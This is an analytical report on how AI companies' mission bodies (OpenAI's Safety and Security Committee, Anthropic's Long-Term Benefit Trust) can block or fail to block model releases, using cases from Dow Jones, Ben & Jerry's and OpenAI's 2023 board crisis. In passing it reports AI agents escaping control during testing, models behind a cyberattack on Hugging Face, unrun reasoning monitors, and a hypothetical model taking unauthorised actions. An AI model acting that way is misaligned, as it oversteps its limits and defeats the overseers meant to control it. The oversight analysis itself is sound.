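The SSC consists of part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to run its grant programs. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March. A lawyer employed by OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the Foundation's behalf in 2025.

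Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial gave critics further evidence. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". He added that OpenAI Group did the research and ensured safety. This division of labor is sensible for research, as Not For Private Gain partly concedes, but it is worrying for oversight, because someone at the nonprofit has to be able to read a safety report and notice what is missing.

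The Foundation seems to have the legal means to fix this. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide whatever staff, models and technical services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The clause gives the Foundation a right to ask for help and does not mention the SSC, although OpenAI Report Card claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Borrowed employees would depend on OpenAI Group for promotion, so a few engineers on the Foundation's own payroll would be more useful than a larger number on loan.

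OpenAI could answer many of these criticisms in the public report on its mission that it must publish at least once a year. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but the first year after the restructuring ended in late October 2026. OpenAI had published no report by September, and none seems to have attracted press coverage since. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the SSC has used its powers, what it learned about the July incident and when, and how much money and staff it has.

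### What the attorneys general can do

The California Attorney General is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The last item is slightly odd, because a move is not on the list of acts that need the Foundation's consent. Delaware's Attorney General has a similar right over the first three. None of these items covers the release of a model, so this clause would not require OpenAI Group to warn either official before releasing one that the whole SSC considered dangerous.

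Only the Foundation and the California Attorney General are parties to the memorandum. If OpenAI Group defied an order from the Foundation's SSC, the Attorney General's claim under the memorandum would therefore be against the Foundation, not the company. The memorandum names the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes but sets no penalties. The Attorney General also has wider powers over charities, and could argue that directors who failed to enforce the Foundation's rights had breached their duties to its mission.

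In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the concessions he secured ensure that "safety will be prioritized". On 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees, over the Hugging Face attack. He sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims he could have brought against any company, and not for breach of the memorandum.

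The suit also bears on how useful notice and information rights are in a serious dispute. The memorandum requires senior OpenAI Group staff to be available to Bonta's office every quarter and OpenAI to give the office timely information about its operations. Yet the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint adds that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out.

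OpenAI disputes this account. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri said that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to adopt specific testing safeguards, which the Foundation cannot impose by withholding consent.

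### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 without deciding when to list (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By 12 September it had decided to delay the listing (Huo 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Later that autumn, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Sostav, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, citing Reuters). OpenAI has not said publicly what would happen to the Class N stock or the SSC's contract if it listed, but nothing in the memorandum makes either of them end at a listing.

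Stockholders' existing power to remove directors could matter more after a listing. Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If votes are proportional to shares and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. Not For Private Gain estimated that a large fundraising in March 2026 may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower that figure to about 86%. New stock sold in a listing would lower it further. Investors could use this power to punish a director for siding with the mission, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

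A listing would need the Foundation's approval if it involved new stock that votes on directors or a charter change that hurt the Class N holder. Under the bargaining model, this veto should be strong because the Foundation could accept the consequences of using it. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March 2026, so it would have another way to pay for its computers. The Foundation could use the veto to ask for the SSC's approval right to go into the charter, where outsiders could read it and OpenAI Group could not amend it quietly. However, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be on both sides of the request.

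Even without such a bargain, a public prospectus may be the first chance to see what the SSC can block. US securities rules generally require a company to describe who controls it and attach its material contracts, though it may redact some terms.

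## What Anthropic's trust can and cannot block

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), works very differently from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, but the few vetoes that outsiders have identified protect the trust's own stock, and none covers model releases.

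### How the trust gained its majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its 2021 fundraising documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the wait to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. It then created the Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The number of directors the trust could elect grew in steps as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and because it thought a young company often works best with few people to satisfy.

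The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised $7 billion in about a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to Time's 2024 article *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But the eight months ran from the board's determination rather than from the day the money arrived, so the board had some control over when the trust would get its majority.

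By September 2026 the charter gave the trust four of the seven board seats. In 2024 the trust was slow to replace a departed director and two of its own five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still vacant in October. The vacancy left the trust without a majority.

### The two shares that choose the board

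Anthropic describes its governance structure as novel in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote and so decides the other three.

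Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds the Class F share. Each founder who remains in the LLC has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority decides, so four founders are enough while all seven remain. Public investors cannot outvote them however many shares they buy.

Selling more stock doesn't reduce the power of Anthropic's trust or its founders. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, by contrast, loses voting weight with every large funding round.

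The trust's majority of four may be less solid than it appears. According to the prospectus, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Press accounts have described one exception, a director whom the trust nominates but whose appointment or removal needs the consent of a board committee. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing by the blogger thezvi, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. These accounts are second-hand, and the charter that took effect with the listing would settle what the exception is.

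If the press accounts are right, the committee has a veto over the trust. The trust would fully control three of the seven seats, one short of a majority, and would need the committee's agreement to fill the seat that decides close votes.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). If that is the committee whose consent the trust needs, one of the company's top managers would help decide who holds the trust's most important seat.

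When most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors of such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Voting for a release that the trustees disliked would not qualify. Anthropic's charter can give the trust a broader right of removal. Unless it does, the trust will lose much of its ability to threaten its own directors with removal at about the time the founders stop counterbalancing it.

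### What needs the trust's consent

When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trust has few known rights over particular decisions, and some of them come from the charter in force before the listing.

| Decision | The trust's known right | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
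| Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock | Veto | September 2026 charter |
| Amending the charter in a way that harms the Class T share's special rights | Veto, through a class vote | Delaware law |
| Transferring a majority of the company's shares | Advance notice | September 2026 charter |
| Transferring a sufficiently capable model | Advance notice | September 2026 charter |
| Changing the company's safety policy | Consultation | The policy itself |
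| Releasing a model | No known veto | |

The two vetoes stop the company from taking away the trust's share or rewriting its rights. They don't let the trustees block managers from launching a model, selling a product to an army or cutting the safety budget. The trust may have other vetoes. Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic has not disclosed the relevant terms.

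Anthropic called the trust's notice rights "protective provisions" in 2023. According to loops, they let the trust learn of a transaction early enough to ask its directors to stop it. An earlier version of the charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a transfer of stock with at least half of the voting power. The trust could contact four directors in that time, but it would have very little time to find and elect new ones.

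The notice right over models probably doesn't cover an ordinary launch. "Transferring" a model suggests giving another company a copy. When Anthropic lets customers use Claude on servers it controls or rents, it keeps the model and sells access to it, so managers could reasonably say they haven't transferred anything.

The trustees' role includes advising on major decisions involving AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. These decisions could well include a risky release, but managers have no known duty to ask for advice on one.

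### Consultation on the safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, the chief executive and the manager in charge of the policy (the responsible scaling officer) propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust.

That version also gave the trust a right to notice much closer to a release. After assessing whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, the same two managers decided whether to deploy it. If they chose to deploy it, they had to share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the trust before release. The policy did not say how long before, so a report sent on the morning of the launch would arguably have complied.

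In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was probably the most consequential change the company had made to its safety commitments, but the consultation clause gave the trustees no power to veto it. They could have warned the directors and later replaced those who ignored the warning. A duty to consult also does not require anyone to publish the advice, so outsiders cannot infer what the trustees thought of version 3.0 from its adoption.

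The OpenAI Foundation can veto changes to OpenAI Group's mission, a stronger right than Anthropic's trust has over the company's scaling policy, which is a comparable document. But this comparison slightly overstates OpenAI's advantage, because a mission states a general purpose in a sentence or two, whereas a scaling policy contains specific promises that managers may find inconvenient. To protect those promises, Anthropic could require the trust's consent before the board weakens any safeguard in the policy, while letting the board strengthen safeguards on its own.

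### Who can override the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it expected most changes to the arrangement to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But it also disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained seats.

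The designers included this stockholder override because nobody had tried such a trust before. They wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but they thought people rarely get something like this right the first time. The argument is serious because the trustees choose their own successors and have no money in the company. If they became negligent or began using their power for another purpose, stockholders without an override might have no practical way to correct them. The rising threshold also made sense, since Anthropic would need less room to experiment as it gained experience.

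Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajorities, so nobody could judge how much protection the trust had. A few investors, perhaps just Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to reach the threshold fairly easily. The trust was meant to resist such investors when their desire for a return conflicted with safety.

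He then obtained the charter from Delaware and found that it required two approvals to change the trust's powers. Stockholder support had to reach what the charter called the Transfer Approval Threshold, and at least 75% of the directors had to agree. The second requirement protects the trust well once it elects a majority of the board. If the trust chose three of five directors, 75% would mean four votes, so at least two of the trust's directors would have to vote to weaken it. If the rule still applies to a board of seven, a change needs six votes, including at least three of the trust's four directors.

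Stein-Perlman took some comfort from this, but he thought his concerns all survived in some form, because the charter is only one place where stockholders might have power over the trust. The trust agreement, which governs the trustees, was secret. It let stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough "enforce" the trust. Someone he consulted said such a clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though Stein-Perlman had not confirmed this. The holding period might even protect the trust, since a hostile investor could not buy shares and use the clause the next day.

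The override is also most likely in the trust agreement, as loops inferred from its absence in the September 2026 charter. An override there could avoid the trust's vetoes over its own stock by leaving the share unchanged and changing who votes it or the instructions they must follow. The charter also refers to a voting agreement, unpublished as of early October, that could restrict how the trust picks directors. In a dispute, the trust agreement or the voting agreement might matter more than the charter.

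The listing has made it less likely that large investors could override the trust, which was one of Stein-Perlman's fears. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, The Tech Portal reported. But according to thezvi, both get Class N shares, which generally have no vote. Those shares become voting stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can transfer votes to a buyer but can't use them itself. Unless the trust agreement counts shares instead of votes, the two largest outside investors can no longer override the trust together.

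On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, who vote through Class E stock. Almost all of an employee's Class E votes depend on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity. The Standard reported that the prospectus also provides for the Class T stock to disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Both accounts suggest that some form of override survived the listing, but they do not establish its threshold, and the thresholds from the earlier charter may no longer apply.

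The Class F share would make the founders hard to leave out of an override. Suppose an override needs 75% of the general vote. The share gives the founders 50.1%, so investors who want to remove the trust must persuade them, because everyone else together has only 49.9%. If the founders want to remove it, they need another 24.9 points, or about half of the remaining votes.

Many supporters of Anthropic's mission will prefer founders to investors in this role. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so they gain less from a rising share price than most executives would. They also left OpenAI to build a company around safety. But the founders include the chief executive and the president. If the trustees opposed a management decision about a release, the people asked to settle the dispute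 with an override would include the managers who made that decision. An override that only outside investors could use would do less damage in that dispute, even if it were worse in most others.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients had the opposite worry and asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Time reported that he told all of them it could not. The trust did not yet elect a majority of the board at that point. The same answer is harder to give now, because four directors chosen by the trust could vote to dismiss the chief executive. If the answer is still right, the most likely reason is that somebody could stop the trust or its directors in time, which is what Stein-Perlman was worried about.

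### When the trustees oppose a release

Suppose the model from the earlier example, which repeatedly took unauthorised actions in testing, is two weeks from launch. The board would vote five to two in favor of the launch, with support from all three directors elected by other stockholders and two of the four elected by the trust. The trustees want to delay the launch until engineers have fixed the fault.

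The trustees first need to know about the fault. Managers may have sent them a safety report. If not, the trustees can request one under their information agreement, although no public deadline requires the company to answer within two weeks. The trustees also need to understand the report. Besides Bernanke, they include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026. The trust looks to thezvi like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. These trustees could follow an argument about risk, but they would probably want an outside expert to examine the test results, which could take several days.

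On the same day, the trustees can start talking to directors, which is the quickest way to stop the launch. They can begin with the board's safety and risk committee, which is made up of two members of the trust's group, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. If both of the trust's directors who favor the launch change their minds, the board votes four to three for a delay, and the trustees don't have to use any formal power. But the trustees can't order a director to vote their way, and a director who thinks the fault is tolerable should say so.

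If persuasion fails, the trustees can replace the two directors. Delaware law generally lets a stockholder act by signing a document instead of voting at a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust could then finish the formalities in a day. Finding two people willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies in the middle of a fight is much harder. The trust had left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months when loops checked. Trustees who want to act quickly should keep a list of candidates who have already agreed to serve.

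The trustees also need to replace both directors, because replacing only one leaves the board four to three in favor of the launch. The disputed seat could therefore decide the outcome. If one of the two directors holds it and the committee refuses to let the trust remove that director, the board still favors the launch. If the committee allows the removal but blocks every replacement, the board splits three to three. Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive normally breaks a tie, and in this example he wants to launch.

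Replacing directors would also make the dispute public. A listed American company generally has four business days to report that a director has left. Investors would learn that the trust had removed two directors shortly before a major launch, and the share price would probably fall. Founders and employees could organize an override, and employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The trustees might still be right to go ahead, but they would need to be very sure of their judgment about the model.

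The new directors' duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they vote, so they have to read the reports and question the managers. The board also has to meet. If everything goes well, a determined trust could get a vote within the two weeks, but one slow response from management or one candidate's withdrawal would push the vote past the launch date.

With a veto, the same trustees would have far less to do.

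| | The LTBT | A mission body with a veto over releases |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Find out about the fault and talk to directors | Receive the company's request for consent |
| To stop the launch | Get four of seven directors to vote for a delay | Decline to sign |
| Time needed | Days if directors agree, weeks or months if it must replace them | None |
| If the trustees cannot decide | The launch goes ahead | The launch waits |
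| If managers ignore the result | The board can dismiss them | The body can ask a court for an injunction |
| After the dispute | It can change who runs the company | The same managers remain |

Trustees with a veto can block a launch by doing nothing, so the company has to persuade them before the launch date. Anthropic's trustees have to persuade or replace other people before that date, and managers who expect opposition can move the launch earlier. The comparison in the table does not depend on the trustees with a veto being braver or better informed.

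The trust still has power after the launch. If customers use the model only through servers Anthropic controls, a new board could turn it off a month later, dismiss the chief executive and require more testing of every future model. Directors who know this may insist on a delay without being asked by the trustees. Anthropic gave a similar example of the trust's purpose in 2023, saying it could give leaders an incentive to evaluate models carefully instead of putting the race to market first. The strength of this incentive depends on whether directors believe the trust would remove them, and no dispute has yet shown publicly whether it would.

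## How a valid veto can still fail

A veto over releases would make it easier for Anthropic's trustees to stop a launch, but even a valid, well-drafted veto can fail. Managers may act without telling the mission body, or reach the same result by a route that doesn't need its consent. The body may also refuse consent and then find the consequences unacceptable, or the company may respond with something the body likes even less. All four have happened, although not every body involved held a strict veto.

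### A test without the safety board's approval

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. Kevin Roose's June 2024 New York Times article, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported that Microsoft might have bypassed the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first.

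Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told Roose that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It said the safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them later. Microsoft and Kokotajlo therefore now agree that testing began without approval.

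OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the missing approval by accident. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Keach Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that an employee mentioned it to one director after a long board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had raised it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says the directors also didn't know that OpenAI had released ChatGPT until afterwards.

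The right to approve a test is of little use to a safety board after the test has run. By then the public has used the model, and refusing approval would mean accusing a partner of breaking the rules over a test that apparently did no great harm. The board could use its veto in time only if the people who wanted to run the test remembered, or chose, to ask first.

A technical lock might have helped. Before a model answers anyone outside the company, the software that runs it could check for a digital approval that only the safety board can issue. Microsoft ran its own servers, so OpenAI would have had to make the lock a condition of handing over the model. Engineers could still remove the lock, but they would have to do so deliberately, which would be hard to pass off as an oversight. Employees also need a protected way to contact the mission body directly, since the director learned about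 India from an employee.

Neither measure helps if the company does not know what is happening. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on those tests. Its managers could not have told the Safety and Security Committee about an attack they had not noticed. A mission body should therefore ask for proof that monitoring is running, as well as reports of what it finds.

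### A removal arranged as a resignation

In 2007, Rupert Murdoch's News Corp agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, feared that Murdoch would interfere with the newspaper's reporting. The deal therefore created a special committee of five outsiders. The company needed the committee's approval to appoint or remove the managing editor, who ran the news pages.

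In April 2008, about four months after the sale closed, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned. He said he had come to believe that the new owners should choose their own editor. About a week later, the committee issued a statement objecting that the company had told it only once the resignation was settled, and should have told it sooner. But the committee did not try to reverse the resignation, and the following month it approved Brauchli's successor, Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had already brought in as publisher.

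On a literal reading, nobody had removed Brauchli, so the committee had nothing to approve. An approval right over removal protects an editor who wants to stay, but an owner can make the job unpleasant and pay the editor well to leave. Once the editor has agreed to go, the committee's refusal would at best keep an unwilling editor working for an owner who wants someone else.

The drafters could have made the clause depend on the managing editor's departure rather than on how it came about. It could have applied whenever the editor "ceases to hold office for any reason other than death or illness", and barred the company from signing or paying a settlement until the committee had interviewed the editor in private and given its consent. The editor would still be free to leave, but the committee could find out why before the terms were final, and tell readers if it did not like the reason.

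The committee still had a veto over Brauchli's successor, probably its strongest protection after he left. It could have refused any candidate too close to Murdoch until the company proposed someone more independent. This would have been awkward, because a newspaper needs an editor every day, but someone on the existing staff could have served as acting editor.

If an AI company's mission body can veto the dismissal of the manager who signs its safety reports, the company could still press the manager to resign by cutting their staff, moving the important decisions elsewhere and offering a generous settlement. A useful clause would also cover resignations, changes of duties and the choice of a successor.

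After becoming Ben & Jerry's parent company, Magnum imposed term limits on the independent directors and changed the bylaws to require directors to sign Magnum's code of business integrity. Some resigned rather than sign, as Fried and Reiter recount. The directors have challenged both changes in court. If Magnum wins, an owner that cannot dismiss a director may still be able to set conditions that the director will not accept.

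### The dismissal that OpenAI's board could not sustain

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Their announcement said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They apparently acted partly because they were concerned about how fast he was turning research into products, although Fried and Reiter allow that personal dislike may also have played a role.

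The directors had the legal right to do this, and the investors had no vote to stop them. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit business, was told only minutes beforehand. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, began campaigning for Altman's return. When a senior manager told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

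Two days after the dismissal, the board named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues to run a new AI research team. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace him. On 22 November the board agreed to Altman's return, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

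The board had used its power to remove the chief executive, which is more disruptive and less flexible than a veto. If a mission body blocks a release, the chief executive stays, the company keeps selling its existing models, and employees have less reason to revolt. The body can also attach a condition or block the release for a limited time, such as six weeks while engineers fix a fault, whereas a board can hardly dismiss a chief executive temporarily.

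A veto, like the OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman, depends on other people's cooperation. When the directors fired him on Friday, they could reasonably expect OpenAI to continue under someone else. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and the staff. If the directors held firm, OpenAI would be left empty while Altman and most of the staff did the same work at a company the nonprofit did not control. Even a director willing to destroy OpenAI for the sake of its mission would have gained little, because the research would have continued elsewhere.

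A valid veto of a model release could still fail if staff are angry enough to leave and a competitor is hiring. Many AI engineers know how to build the next model and own stock whose value depends on it. Fried and Reiter expect this to deter OpenAI's current directors from holding back its research, since key engineers could take an abandoned project to another company or start their own.

With better preparation, the directors' 2023 decision might have held, or they might have decided against it. They gave the public one vague reason and had not secured the support of their own interim chief executive. A mission body planning a controversial refusal should first agree on what the company will sell in the meantime and write an explanation for employees. It also needs to know what the largest partners will do. Any partner's license to the company's technology should exclude models the body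 has blocked. Otherwise the partner could hire the team and finish the same model.

### An attempt to end sales that made them permanent

Ben & Jerry's had licensed an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, to make and sell its ice cream since the late 1980s. His sales area included Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. In July 2020 the independent board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there. Fried and Reiter write that he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they are.

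On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The company said it would end sales in the occupied territories but keep the brand in Israel "through a different arrangement". The Unilever-appointed chief executive had added the promise to stay in Israel against the board's wishes. The board publicly accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

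Refusing to renew a license has much the same effect as a veto. Zinger needed the consent of Ben & Jerry's to continue under the old arrangement, and the independent board claimed the right to withhold it. But the refusal could work as a veto only if the license was the only way to sell the ice cream, and the board had given Unilever more than 17 months to find another way.

Unilever had strong reasons to look for a way around the board's decision, because at least six American states had ordered their pension funds to sell its securities under laws against boycotts of Israel, and Zinger had sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the business in Israel and the territories to him outright, including the Hebrew version of the brand name and the right to register an Arabic one. Zinger, who had held only a license with an expiry date before the board acted, could now sell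 the ice cream indefinitely.

The board sued on 5 July, after the transfer had closed. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage, but in August 2022 the federal judge Andrew Carter refused an injunction because Ben & Jerry's had not shown irreparable harm. The board might have done better to sue as soon as Unilever began looking for a "different arrangement", but it would have needed to know what Unilever was planning.

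The most useful safeguard would have been a clause requiring the board's consent to any license, sale or transfer of the brand name, in any language or territory, which would have left much less to argue about. The board said its existing rights covered the transfer, but Unilever said they did not, because it controlled the company's finances and operations. Without a clearer clause, the directors needed to work out Unilever's best alternative to complying before they announced anything. Trustees who block an AI model's release could be bypassed in the same way if the company can sell the model to a less careful competitor.

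The board did get something from the dispute. Under the settlement of December 2022 and a later amendment, Unilever agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping them directly. It also agreed to pay $5 million in total to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever had to consent to her choices, but could not unreasonably withhold that consent. It rejected the first two groups she chose, which Fried and Reiter describe as supporters of the boycott movement, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

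### Fried and Reiter's case for a stockholder override

Fried and Reiter of Harvard treat the events at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's as examples of the same mistake. They call the people in charge "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for a social purpose. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined such guardians with investors whose interests conflict sharply with the mission.

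Companies controlled by other foundations do not count, in their view. Bosch and Patagonia have a public purpose but no outside investors. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, has outside investors, but the foundation that controls it needs the company's profits to pay for its charitable work, so the foundation and the investors mostly want the same thing.

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can link a manager's pay to profit, but nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to reward guardians for producing it. They accept the usual criticism that guardians will do too little, because employees, founders and investors all push for growth, but add that guardians may also do too much, since nobody can dismiss them for a bad decision. In the worst case, which they call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter believe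 this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where sales in Israel became permanent, and at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and several of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left.

Their remedy is an override like Anthropic's, which they call a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly as a threat, because trustees who know stockholders can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike what the guardians are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off".

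Guardians may also back off when they are right. Fried and Reiter reply that most stockholders are unlikely to oppose the trust's directors when humanity really is at risk, and that those who do may fear public criticism or government action. They expect stockholders to use an override mainly against guardians whom most people consider unreasonable.

The paper is more cautious than its language about "spectacular failure" suggests. It does not claim that guardians will always fail, and it leaves open whether society would benefit from leaving OpenAI's guardians without an override. It concedes that an override makes it more likely that guardians will do too little. It also discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

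### How far two failures support the argument

Anthropic has not had a public crisis of this kind, so the evidence that guardians do too much comes from two companies. If half of all such arrangements would eventually fail, two randomly chosen ones would both fail a quarter of the time. If only a third would fail, the chance would be one in nine. Two cases show that the danger exists but give little indication of how common it is.

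Both companies also provide evidence that these rights can work. Ben & Jerry's and its independent board avoided an open conflict with Unilever for about twenty years. According to the board, closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, would have devastated the local economy, and its objection in 2008 led Unilever to drop the plan. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee's chair has testified to two formal requests to delay a model, which apparently caused no crisis. Successful uses of a veto attract less attention than failures, and some never become public.

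The harm to Unilever's investors is harder to attribute than the paper implies. The paper reports that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it acknowledges that Unilever also published disappointing results then. The Business Insider article it cites blamed the fall on rising commodity prices. The paper also mentions that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, resigned during the dispute. The headline of the Reuters article it cites for his departure mentions a failed deal with the drug maker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor, but not the ice cream dispute. The boycott did hurt Unilever, since pension funds sold its stock, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes.

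It is also debatable whether the directors achieved the opposite of their mission. They at least kept the English trademarks from going to Zinger, and they won money for Palestinian farmers. But their central aim was to take the ice cream off sale in the territories, and Fried and Reiter are right about that part.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws a nearly opposite lesson from the same company. It argues that the main danger for a subsidiary with a social purpose is an unchecked parent company, and that the law should give such subsidiaries more protection. On this view, the board failed because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business to someone else, and a stronger veto would have prevented the bad outcome. The facts fit both accounts, since the board made a risky decision without answering to anyone and had too little power to make it last.

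Whether Altman's dismissal made OpenAI less safe depends on what would have happened without it. Sutskever and Murati had disagreed with Altman and might have left anyway. Murati had also signed the letter demanding his return, so her later departure is weak evidence that the dismissal drove out people who supported its aims. An ordinary board can also dismiss a chief executive, though Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have done it this way. That seems right, but poor planning explains much of the dismissal's failure.

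An override would have changed these two cases less than the argument implies. Unilever was Ben & Jerry's only stockholder, so an override would have let it remove the board in 2021, and the sales in Israel would have continued, as they did without one. At OpenAI, employees and Microsoft reversed the dismissal within five days without an override, and a formal investor vote would probably have taken longer.

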